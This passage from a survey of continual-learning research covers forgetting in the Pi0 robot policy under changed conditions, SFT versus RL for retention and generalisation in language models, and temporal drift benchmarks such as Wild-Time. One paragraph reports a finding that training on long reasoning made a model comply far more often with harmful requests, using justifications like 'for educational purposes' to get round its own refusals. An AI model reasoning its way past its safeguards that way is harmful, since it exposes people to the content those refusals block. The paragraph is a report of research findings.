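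Liu and colleagues also found that some lost skills were easy to recover. They took the image-text part of Pi0 after it had learned one further task and retrained the policy on the previous task's full dataset. Pi0 returned to its earlier peak in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while the small policy needed 33% to 187%. Much of the relevant knowledge had therefore survived in Pi0, even when the policy could no longer use it.

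### The same skills under changed conditions

Liu and colleagues tested each skill under the conditions in which the policy had learned it. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Adrià Ruiz and colleagues repeated the Pi0 experiment, again with 1,000 stored frames per task, and tested the same checkpoints on LIBERO-Plus. This benchmark keeps LIBERO's tasks but changes one condition at a time: the background, lighting, camera position, object layout, robot's starting position, wording of the instruction or sensor noise.

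The table shows Pi0's average success rate just after it learned each task, and its later forgetting. The OOD figures are averages over the seven kinds of change.

| Suite | Success after learning, ID | Success after learning, OOD | Forgetting, ID | Forgetting, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.017 | 0.42 |
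| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

Pi0 kept its skills almost perfectly under the original conditions but lost most of its ability to perform them when conditions changed. Its out-of-distribution success rate often fell to about zero after training on one or two more tasks.

Before any forgetting could occur, the changed conditions lowered success by 0.27 on Spatial, 0.27 on Object, 0.25 on Goal and 0.38 on LIBERO-10. New lighting was the least harmful change, and it raised success on Spatial from 0.79 to 0.86. A new starting position for the robot was the most harmful change on Spatial and Object, reducing success on Object from 0.91 to 0.21. On Goal, rewording the instructions was slightly worse than a new starting position, with a success rate of 0.25 compared with 0.26. On LIBERO-10, the most harmful change was a new camera position, which reduced success to 0.09.

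A policy with low initial success has little to lose, so Pi0's OOD forgetting score of 0.16 on LIBERO-10 does not indicate better retention. The forgetting measure counts the last of the ten tasks as zero, because no training follows it. If that task was about as difficult as the others, the highest possible OOD forgetting scores were roughly 0.47 on Spatial, 0.58 on Object, 0.42 on Goal and 0.16 on LIBERO-10. Pi0 therefore lost around five-sixths of its OOD success on Spatial and Object, and nearly all of it on Goal and LIBERO-10.

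These changes leave the task itself the same, so robustness and retention should be compatible here, but replay did not preserve both.

The stored frames are one possible reason for the loss of robustness, since all of them come from the original conditions. Ruiz and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps per task with batches of eight, half of each batch replayed. During the second task, Pi0 would have trained on each stored frame from the first about 40 times. This much repetition could fit the policy closely to a narrow set of images. The experiment shows that replay failed to protect robustness, but it doesn't show that replay caused the loss, because it has no OOD results for sequential training without replay or for joint training.

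Del Rio and colleagues' experiment with replay and fonts did not show whether OOD accuracy had fallen. Ruiz and colleagues measured OOD success starting when Pi0 learned each task, so they could tell that it declined.

### Information that the policy can no longer use

On Spatial and Object, some tasks kept part of their OOD success at certain checkpoints, and these tasks and checkpoints were largely the same whichever condition had changed. The average correlation between kinds of change was 0.73 on Spatial and 0.82 on Object. These correlations stayed almost the same after Ruiz and colleagues allowed for differences in ID success, so easy tasks do not explain them. If Pi0 had separate difficulties with cameras, wording and lighting, the patterns would probably have differed more. The researchers suggest a common cause in the policy's internal representations.

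To locate it, they ran different checkpoints on the same recorded scenes and compared the resulting features at three points in the network. The vision encoder changed little, even though training could change all of its weights and only make low-rank updates to the later parts. Its similarity scores differed by at most 0.02 between ID and OOD data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The features that combine images and language drifted slightly but consistently more on OOD data. The largest difference was in the module that generates movements, though results there varied more between tasks.

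When Liu and colleagues swapped parts between checkpoints, they had found more forgetting in the image-text part than in the movement module. Their test measured in-distribution performance with only ten replay samples per task, so the two findings do not conflict directly.

Ruiz and colleagues then used linear probes to find out whether the features still contained useful information. Here the probes estimate a position, either that of the robot's wrist or that of the object it is handling. They compared three probes:

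1. One trained and tested on ID scenes, which usually performed best.
2. One trained on ID scenes and tested on OOD scenes, which usually failed.
3. One trained and tested on OOD scenes, which recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The probe transferred from ID to OOD scenes was the worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the wrist and 92.9% for the object. For the object, its median R² was −1.32 on the combined image and language features and −3.33 on the movement features. Both values are worse than the R² of 0 that comes from always guessing the average position.

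For example, suppose a feature equals an object's position in familiar scenes but the position plus 10 under a new camera. The formula "position = feature", fitted to the familiar scenes, will be wrong by 10 in every scene from the new camera, although the feature still determines the position exactly. A probe trained on the new camera's scenes only has to learn to subtract 10.

The policy's own movement module may have the same problem, since it learned to interpret features from ID scenes. But the successful OOD probe was trained on OOD data, which the policy never received. The percentages also pool all the checkpoints, so they can't show whether the mismatch grew as success fell. All of this evidence is correlational, and establishing a cause would require changing the representations directly and observing the effect on behaviour.

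The main result is also limited because it comes from one model, one replay method and one random seed, and some combinations of task and condition had only four test scenes. The small samples matter little for averages over a whole suite, and forgetting under changed conditions was large in every suite. It is unknown whether GR00T or a policy with more varied replay would forget as much.

### Unseen tasks and familiar tasks under new conditions

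Zero-shot degradation and the losses in Pi0 both concern data outside the training distribution, but they affect different abilities. Suppose CLIP trains on aircraft and then on cars. If it becomes worse at recognising flowers, which it has not trained on, that is zero-shot degradation. It shows OOD forgetting if it still recognises aircraft in clear photographs but has become worse at recognising them in fog.

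This difference affects which remedies can work. The original CLIP already recognises many flowers, so it can serve as a teacher to preserve that ability in later versions. It is a poor teacher for aircraft in fog, because it identifies only a quarter of aircraft even in ordinary photographs. The model from just after learning aircraft would be a better teacher, provided that the reference images also covered poor visibility. TASSO uses the model from the previous step as its teacher, but its benchmark can't test this because it has no altered versions of the learned datasets.

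Peng and colleagues tested continually trained CLIP models on matching photographs with captions in two outside datasets, and found that a high Transfer score on unseen tasks did not guarantee good performance there. *Stabilizing Zero-Shot Prediction* reports that models with stable zero-shot predictions also forgot less of their learned tasks. Neither result covers learned tasks under new conditions, where Pi0 failed despite near-perfect retention. Ruiz and colleagues tested each Pi0 checkpoint only on tasks it had already learned, so it is unknown whether the model also became worse at tasks it had not yet learned.

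## Language models: retention and generalisation under supervised and reinforcement training

Retention is a language model's performance on old benchmarks after training on a new task. OOD generalisation is its performance on variants of the new task that were missing from the training data. For example, a model that learns a card game fails at retention if it becomes worse at following instructions, and fails at OOD generalisation if it can no longer play the game when the value of a king changes.

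Most studies of language models measure only retention or only generalisation. Many of them compare supervised fine-tuning on given answers with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

### Given answers and the model's own answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of answers written by people or by another model. It minimises

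L_SFT = −E[ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from the given answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model answers the prompt itself, and training makes its better answers more likely:

L_RL = −E[ A(x, y) log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from the model.

The advantage A(x, y) compares an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. In most experiments below, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Data are on-policy if the current model generated them and off-policy otherwise.

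SFT trains a model to produce a particular wording as well as the right answer, while this kind of RL rewards any correct wording. Suppose a model can answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "four" or something wrong. The table gives invented probabilities for each answer before training, after idealised RL, and after SFT on data that always use "four".

| Model | "4" | "four" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
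| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After RL | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% |
| After SFT | 1% | 98% | 1% |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but SFT has changed the model's behaviour much more.

### Changed rules and changed images

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested OOD generalisation on two tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from the values of four cards, using each card once. In a navigation task, it had to follow written directions through real streets.

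Each task had tests with changed rules and tests with changed images. In the card task, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed-rule test. The navigation model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. For the changed-image tests, the card model trained on black cards and was tested on red ones, while the navigation model trained on routes in New York and was tested on routes in cities around the world.

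SFT and RL started from the same checkpoint, which had already received some SFT, and used equal amounts of compute. The table gives percentage scores on the changed tests. The changed-rule navigation scores count individual steps.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rule, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Changed rule, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
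| Changed rule, navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Changed rule, navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Routes in other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. The prompt includes the current rule, so a model that reads it could answer correctly in both versions of the game. But because the rule never changes during training, a model can do equally well there by always treating a king as 10, a shortcut that fails on the changed-rule test.

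Some of the SFT results also show forgetting. The starting checkpoint chose the correct step 80.8% of the time when it had to use "left" and "right". After SFT on compass directions, this fell to 1.3%.

RL's gains on the changed card rule were only 3 to 3.5 points, and the model still failed most games. RL training let the model revise its answers after feedback from a checker. The OOD gain on the text version of the game rose from 0.48 points with one round of checking to 5.99 points with ten.

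RL also needed a suitable starting point. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every RL run failed because the model's rambling answers gave the checker nothing to reward. RL could not restore OOD performance after too much SFT. On the image version of the card game, SFT did worse than RL even under the original rule, so poor generalisation was not SFT's only problem.

### Training length, data and model size

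Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that SFT can generalise well under the right conditions. They trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning written by a larger model and filtered for correct answers. They then tested the trained models on mathematics, programming, science and general abilities.

After one pass through the data, performance improved a lot in mathematics but little in some other subjects, and instruction following got worse. These results resembled earlier reports of weak generalisation. With eight passes, performance on several of the non-mathematics tests fell at first and then rose above its starting level, so stopping early would have led a researcher to conclude that SFT did not generalise.

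When the number of updates was limited, repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. In one comparison, two models each trained for 640 steps with a batch size of 32. The model that made eight passes over 2,500 problems scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while the model that made one pass over 20,000 problems scored 46.8%. Ren and colleagues saw clear overfitting mainly when they combined 16 passes with a high learning rate that did not decay.

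The type of data mattered even more. The table gives results, in per cent, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as to use a required format.

| Training data | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
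| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same problems, final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human solutions lowered all four scores, although the questions were the same. The arithmetic game Countdown contains little mathematical knowledge, but training on it still helped with programming and science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the long reasoning taught the model general procedures, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, filtering the supervised examples for image-text models to narrow the gap with RL.

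The benefits were smaller for weaker models. Trained on the same mathematics data, the 8-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models improved less than the 14-billion one, and the 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. The small models also kept writing long answers, as if they had copied the length of the reasoning without learning to use it.

Training on long reasoning substantially raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded, while training on only the final solutions to the same problems raised it much less. Self-justifications such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 6.3% of responses to harmful requests before training, 31.0% after training on final solutions, and 67.3% after training on long reasoning. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to work around obstacles, including its own refusals.

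These results do not contradict those of Chu and colleagues, because the two studies measured different kinds of generalisation. Moving from mathematics to programming tests transfer between subjects, whereas Chu and colleagues tested changed versions of the same task. A model could transfer its reasoning to programming and still fail at a card game with changed rules because it assumes that a king is always worth 10.

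### Distance from the old model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how well models retain old abilities under SFT and RL. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot policy to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Because a learning rate that suits SFT may not suit RL, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best combinations of performance on new and old tasks.

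Models trained with RL learned the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. Models trained with SFT performed similarly on the new tasks but lost much more on the old ones, especially after training on mathematics. Larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, still showed this trade-off under SFT on the science questions.

To explain the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues looked at how far training had moved each model from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model π₀ and the new model π:

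KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log[ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ],

averaged over prompts from the new task. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. It becomes large when the new model rarely gives answers that the old one often gave. In the "2 + 2" example, it is 0.43 after RL and 2.74 after SFT, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Measuring it requires no data from old tasks.

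RL tends to keep this distance small because it builds on answers the model already gives. Suppose training samples answers from the old model and keeps only the correct ones. In the example, this leaves "4" and "four" in their original ratio of three to one. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖π₀ restricted to correct answers) − log P₀(correct),

where P₀(correct) is the old model's chance of being right. The last term is the same for every q, so the closest choice is the old distribution with its wrong answers removed. Its distance from the old model is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. A model that always answers "four" is at a distance of ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

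The researchers prove that, under suitable conditions, RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy, π₀. One condition is that the set of possible policies has a convenient mathematical form, which neural networks generally lack. The proof also measures closeness by KL(π‖π₀), whereas KL(π₀‖π) best predicted forgetting in the experiments. The proof therefore explains why RL tends to stay close to the starting policy, but does not guarantee that RL will forget little.

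### A test with digits and clothing

Shenfeld and colleagues used an experiment called ParityMNIST to test the KL explanation more thoroughly. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise items of clothing. They then continued training it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

The network still had to name a digit, but any digit of the same parity as the one in the image counted as correct. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any answer of the right parity. All the methods could reach high accuracy, but they led to different distributions over the correct answers.

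Across roughly 500 runs per method, a curve based on KL(π₀‖π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in weights explained only 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information, the measure of importance that EWC uses. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

Next, the researchers built a supervised training set that kept KL as small as possible. For each image, they removed the wrong answers from the original network's predictions, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and drew labels from the result. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL at the same accuracy on the new task. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers it led the model to prefer.

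RL usually learns from both right and wrong answers, while SFT learns only from right ones. A further experiment ruled out this difference as the reason RL forgets less. On the science questions, a version of RL that ignored its wrong answers still forgot little, while an off-policy method that used wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT.

All these scores measure old abilities under ordinary test conditions. They would not detect a loss like the one in the robot policy Pi0, which kept its skills in familiar scenes but lost them in new ones.

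### Where the KL explanation falls short

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that models forgot less with RL than with SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown game. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, gain is the improvement on the new task and drop is the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points.

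| Model and new task | Gain, SFT | Drop, SFT | Gain, GRPO | Drop, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

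SFT improved more at following instructions, but RL always forgot less. The Countdown results show that RL did not retain old abilities merely by learning less. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the old model made little difference in most cases. A simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation also forgot little.

KL predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. RL had the smallest KL and the least forgetting, but when two kinds of SFT were compared, the one with the smaller KL often did not have less forgetting. One kind used answers from the larger model, and the other, Self-SFT, used correct answers that the original model had generated before training. The table gives results for the two smaller models.

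| Model and new task | Drop, Self-SFT | KL, Self-SFT | Drop, SFT | KL, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 |

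In four of the six rows, the method with the larger KL forgot less. The overall correlation may be weak partly because it combines tasks with very different KL values. After GRPO training on Countdown, for example, the Llama model had a KL of 70.6 and no loss on other tasks. But differences between tasks cannot explain the reversals within a row. Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

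Self-SFT caused severe forgetting, which also complicates the theory, because keeping only the old model's correct answers should give the correct distribution closest to the old model. The model may have forgotten because it trained only on the correct answers among five samples per prompt, and fitting so few answers too closely moves a model away from the wider distribution they came from. The measured KL values for the Llama model on general knowledge fit this explanation, at 39.3 for Self-SFT and 4.1 for GRPO.

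Chen and colleagues suggest a different explanation based on separate modes, or clusters of likely behaviour. In a simulation where one mode represented old knowledge and another the new task, an RL-like objective moved the new mode to its target and left the old one almost intact, while an SFT-like objective took probability from the old mode. But when the model had only one mode, the RL-like objective caused slightly more forgetting than the SFT-like one. It also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from the model's starting behaviour.

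### Forgetting caused by style

Training on correct answers can cause a model to forget, even if it learns nothing false. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple classifier that has several ways to express each of two answers. A teacher always gives the right answer but prefers some wordings to others. SFT teaches the model this preference, while RL rewards every correct wording equally.

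The classifier outputs the wording with the highest score, which is the sum of a part shared by all wordings of the same answer and a part for the wording's style. Suppose that on an old example the correct answer is "yes", with a shared score of 1.0, and "no" has a shared score of 0.6. With no style preferences, the classifier answers correctly. If SFT on a new task then adds 0.7 to one wording of "no" and subtracts 0.7 from another, the first scores 1.3, which is higher than the 1.0 for "yes". The classifier now gets the old example wrong, although the shared scores still favour "yes".

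For any one example, SFT and RL move the shared scores in the same direction. But if the classifier starts without style preferences, RL with exact updates never creates any. Liang and colleagues prove that when both methods start with perfect accuracy on the old task, RL keeps it, while SFT makes errors for part of training. This result requires the new task's inputs to have a non-zero average and the teacher's preference to be stronger for one answer than for the other. With enough further training in sufficiently small steps, SFT's errors disappear.

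In simulations of eight tasks with 25 examples each, RL also made errors, but fewer than SFT. When the researchers approximated unlimited data, the gap vanished if the teachers had no preferences or the inputs averaged zero. The study did not test a language model, but it may explain why training on the two sets of arbitrary labels in ParityMNIST caused more forgetting than RL. Both 0 and 4 are correct answers for any even digit, so always choosing 0 is a preference about style.

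### Supervised training near the model's own answers

If on-policy data protect old abilities, supervised training may be able to use them too. Chen and colleagues tested a version of SFT in which the model generates new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trains on the correct ones. It matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. Self-SFT used answers from the original model throughout, so updating the answers as the model changed seems to have mattered.

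This approach still needs a way to check answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid this by using the model as its own teacher. The teacher sees a question x together with an expert's example answer c, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's by minimising

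L = KL( π_student(·|x) ‖ π_teacher(·|x, c) ).

In practice, reversing the two distributions worked better. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes as the student learns. LwF also uses a model's earlier outputs as targets, but to preserve old behaviour, whereas here the example answer adds new information to the teacher's outputs.

On a test of software tools, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right tool call 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time as the teacher, when it was shown an example answer. The example contained a correct answer that the teacher could have copied, but the researchers read 50 of its responses and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with ordinary SFT. This comparison does not include the student after training.

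Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. Under SFT, performance on each task fell when training on the next began. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills while learning the later ones. The researchers report that self-distillation also generalised better than SFT on both ID and OOD tests.

Changing the weight of each token is a simpler option. An ordinary SFT loss weights all tokens equally. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, give a token to which the model assigns probability q the weight

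w(q) = q × max(0, logit(0.93) − logit(q)), where logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)).

The weight is about 0.07 at q = 0.01, 1.29 at q = 0.5 and 0 at q = 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that are plausible under the model but not yet learned well, and gives little weight to very unlikely tokens, which could pull the model far from its starting point. Sabbaghi and colleagues report better results than SFT on mathematics and programming tests, and a better balance between new and old abilities after training on science questions.

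### Longer pretraining and sensitivity to updates

The same amount of fine-tuning can damage one model more than another. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. They chose the learning rate that gave each checkpoint the best result on the new task.

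Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always improved the model. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard reasoning and question-answering benchmarks. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint performed about as well as one with half as much pretraining. The reasoning and question-answering benchmarks measure retention, because they test abilities the model had before fine-tuning, although Springer and colleagues call them out-of-distribution.

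The effect varied with the new task and the model. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B to interpret images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill but made the model lose more performance on old benchmarks. They found no such decline after fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from different points in a schedule that gradually lowered the learning rate, which might have affected the result. The researchers therefore pretrained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and completed the schedule for each. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the ability to predict pretraining text declined more in models with more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

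Lowering the learning rate reduced the damage but could leave the model worse at the new task. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned 30-million-parameter model worse at predicting pretraining text for four of six fine-tuning datasets. It also made the model worse at the new task for two of the six, one of which was among those four.

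A two-layer linear network shows how more pretraining can increase forgetting. During pretraining, the network learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Suppose a feature should have strength 1 for the pretraining task and 3 for the new one. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, it stays at 0 during fine-tuning and adds 1² = 1 to the error on the old task. If the network learns it during pretraining, fine-tuning moves it from 1 to 3, which adds (3 − 1)² = 4 to that error.

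Learning this feature therefore made the final model worse at the old task, although the feature was useful before fine-tuning. It also let the model learn the new task, where a feature stuck at 0 would have caused an error of 3² = 9. In this example, extra pretraining improves plasticity but harms retention. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights delays the harm but leaves a larger error on the new task.

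These results resemble those for image models, which lose more robustness when they have had more pretraining, though the linear example does not show that the cause is the same. They also show that a small change in weights does not guarantee a small effect, because the effect depends on how sensitive the model has become.

### Measuring both outcomes in the same models

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. SFT improved the intended skills but lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. For the eight mathematics models, average accuracy on AIME rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, while the IFEval score for following instructions fell from 71.3% to 52.7%.

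Three of the models learned to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions. Tang and colleagues also tested them on descriptions in other languages, which measured both OOD generalisation and retention of an old ability. The average error fell from 85.6 to 59.6, so part of the new skill transferred to languages absent from the fine-tuning data. But the models answered in the user's language only 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3% before fine-tuning.

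In their remedy, the fine-tuned model answers first, and the original model then uses that answer to write its own. On the meal descriptions in other languages, the error was 63.6 and 73.7% of answers were in the right language. This recovers most of both abilities without further training, but requires running both models for every question.

Tang and colleagues did not include RL. Ren and colleagues came closer to a full comparison by training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with both SFT and GRPO, using the same questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, including those outside mathematics, while results on general abilities were mixed. The comparison did not match the methods' total compute, and SFT also benefited from a larger model's detailed reasoning. It tested transfer to other subjects rather than to changed rules within the same task.

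Neither RL nor supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is generally better at both retention and OOD generalisation. RL has generally retained earlier performance better, but SFT on answers close to the model's own can match it and, in ParityMNIST, exceeded it. On OOD generalisation, RL did better in the card and navigation tests, while SFT with long, correct reasoning did better in the matched comparison on reasoning benchmarks. A more decisive experiment would train the same checkpoint separately with each method, then test both resulting models on the old benchmarks and on changed versions of the new task.

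## Data that drifts over time: invariant methods, continual methods and adaptation at test time

In data collected over many years, the inputs, the shortcuts and the correct answers can all change together, in an order that no researcher chose. Dated data also let researchers test a single model for both goals. For a model trained on data up to 2015, accuracy on earlier years measures retention and accuracy on later years measures OOD generalisation.

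### Training on the past and testing on the future

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, tested continual and invariant methods on the same drifting data. Their benchmark has six tasks:

- labelling gender in American school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013
- identifying land use in satellite images from 2002 to 2017
- predicting from hospital records of 2008 to 2019 whether a patient will return within 15 days
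- predicting from the same records whether a patient will die in hospital
- sorting news headlines from 2012 to 2018 into 11 topics
- sorting the titles of papers on the preprint server arXiv, from 2007 to 2022, into 172 subject categories

The benchmark has two protocols. In the fixed-split protocol, a model trains on all data up to a chosen date and is tested on each later period. In the streaming protocol, the model is tested after every period on the next few periods, much as a company would use a model it updates regularly. Yao and colleagues report that results from the two protocols mostly agree, and the results below come from the fixed split.

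Invariant methods need data divided into environments, but dated data arrive as one continuous stream. Yao and colleagues therefore slid a window along the timeline and treated each position as an environment. For example, a three-year window over six years of data gives four environments: years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6. They applied IRM and group DRO to these windows, along with CORAL, which penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the model's features. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so a method may learn less about shortcuts from them than from two separate hospitals. Using windows without overlap raised IRM's accuracy on satellite images from 45.0% to 49.7% but lowered it on yearbook portraits from 80.5% to 77.2%.

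The table gives average performance on the later periods, except in the first row, which shows ERM on fresh examples from the training years. The mortality column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the percentage chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The other columns give percentage accuracy.

| Method | Yearbook | Satellite | Readmission | Mortality | Headlines | Paper titles |
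|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training years | 98.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 | 90.9 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| ERM | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning in sequence | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| CORAL | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| Group DRO | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| IRM | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |

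ERM lost 4 to 18.5 points on the later periods. These losses probably overstate the usual effect of time, because Yao and colleagues chose the split date that gave the largest gap.

No family of methods did best on every task. On the readmission and paper-title tasks, all four continual methods that Yao and colleagues tested beat all five invariant ones. This contradicts their statement that continual methods did worse than invariant ones on every task except the yearbook.

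On paper titles, fine-tuning beat ERM by 4.4 points and IRM by 14.6. The use of titles changed over time. For example, Yao and colleagues note that titles about attacks on neural networks used to belong mainly to computer security but gradually became more common in machine learning. ERM averages the old and new usage, while fine-tuning favours the most recent years. ERM reached 52.1% when it was also trained on data from the later years, and fine-tuning closed about 70% of the gap between the two ERM results without using any of that data. Invariant methods such as IRM discard features whose meaning changes, which may have removed much of the useful information here.

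The order reversed on mortality, where CORAL scored 78.0, ERM 72.9 and fine-tuning 63.4. ERM's standard deviation over three runs was 9.0 points, so CORAL's lead over ERM could easily be noise. Fine-tuning's deficit is better supported, because it still scored about 12 points below ERM when both had only 30% of the data from each period.

On satellite images, ERM scored about 10 points higher than every continual method and 5 to 10 points higher than the three invariant methods in the table. Two other invariant methods, which blend pairs of training images, came within 2 points of ERM.

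These scores cover only later years, but the experiment with 30% of the data also measured accuracy on new examples from the training years, which gives some idea of retention. On paper titles, fine-tuning scored about 3 points lower than ERM on the training years (50.3% against 53.6%) and about 3 points higher on later years (48.9% against 46.1%). On mortality, fine-tuning scored lower on both the training years (87.9% against 89.5%) and later years (59.2% against 71.1%).

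### Later data can also be harder

A fall in accuracy over time doesn't prove that a model failed to keep up, because the later examples may be harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, measure this by comparing a model from year t with one that trained on the test year τ itself:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

where A(t, τ) is the accuracy in year τ of a model trained up to or on year t. If an old model scores 77% and a model trained on the test year scores 86%, the ratio is about 0.90, so the old model has kept 90% of what was achievable. Around 1970, one method's accuracy on yearbook portraits dropped from 99% on current data to 77% on later data, but the average ratio stayed near 90%. Male and female portraits had become harder to tell apart.

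Yao and colleagues had concluded that difficulty did not explain their gaps, because adding later data to the training set raised ERM's average on most tasks. On the yearbook portraits, the average reached 94.6%, but accuracy in the worst test year was still only 78.6%, which supports Iovine and colleagues for at least some years. On readmission, adding later data lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2%, so this task gives little evidence of harmful drift.

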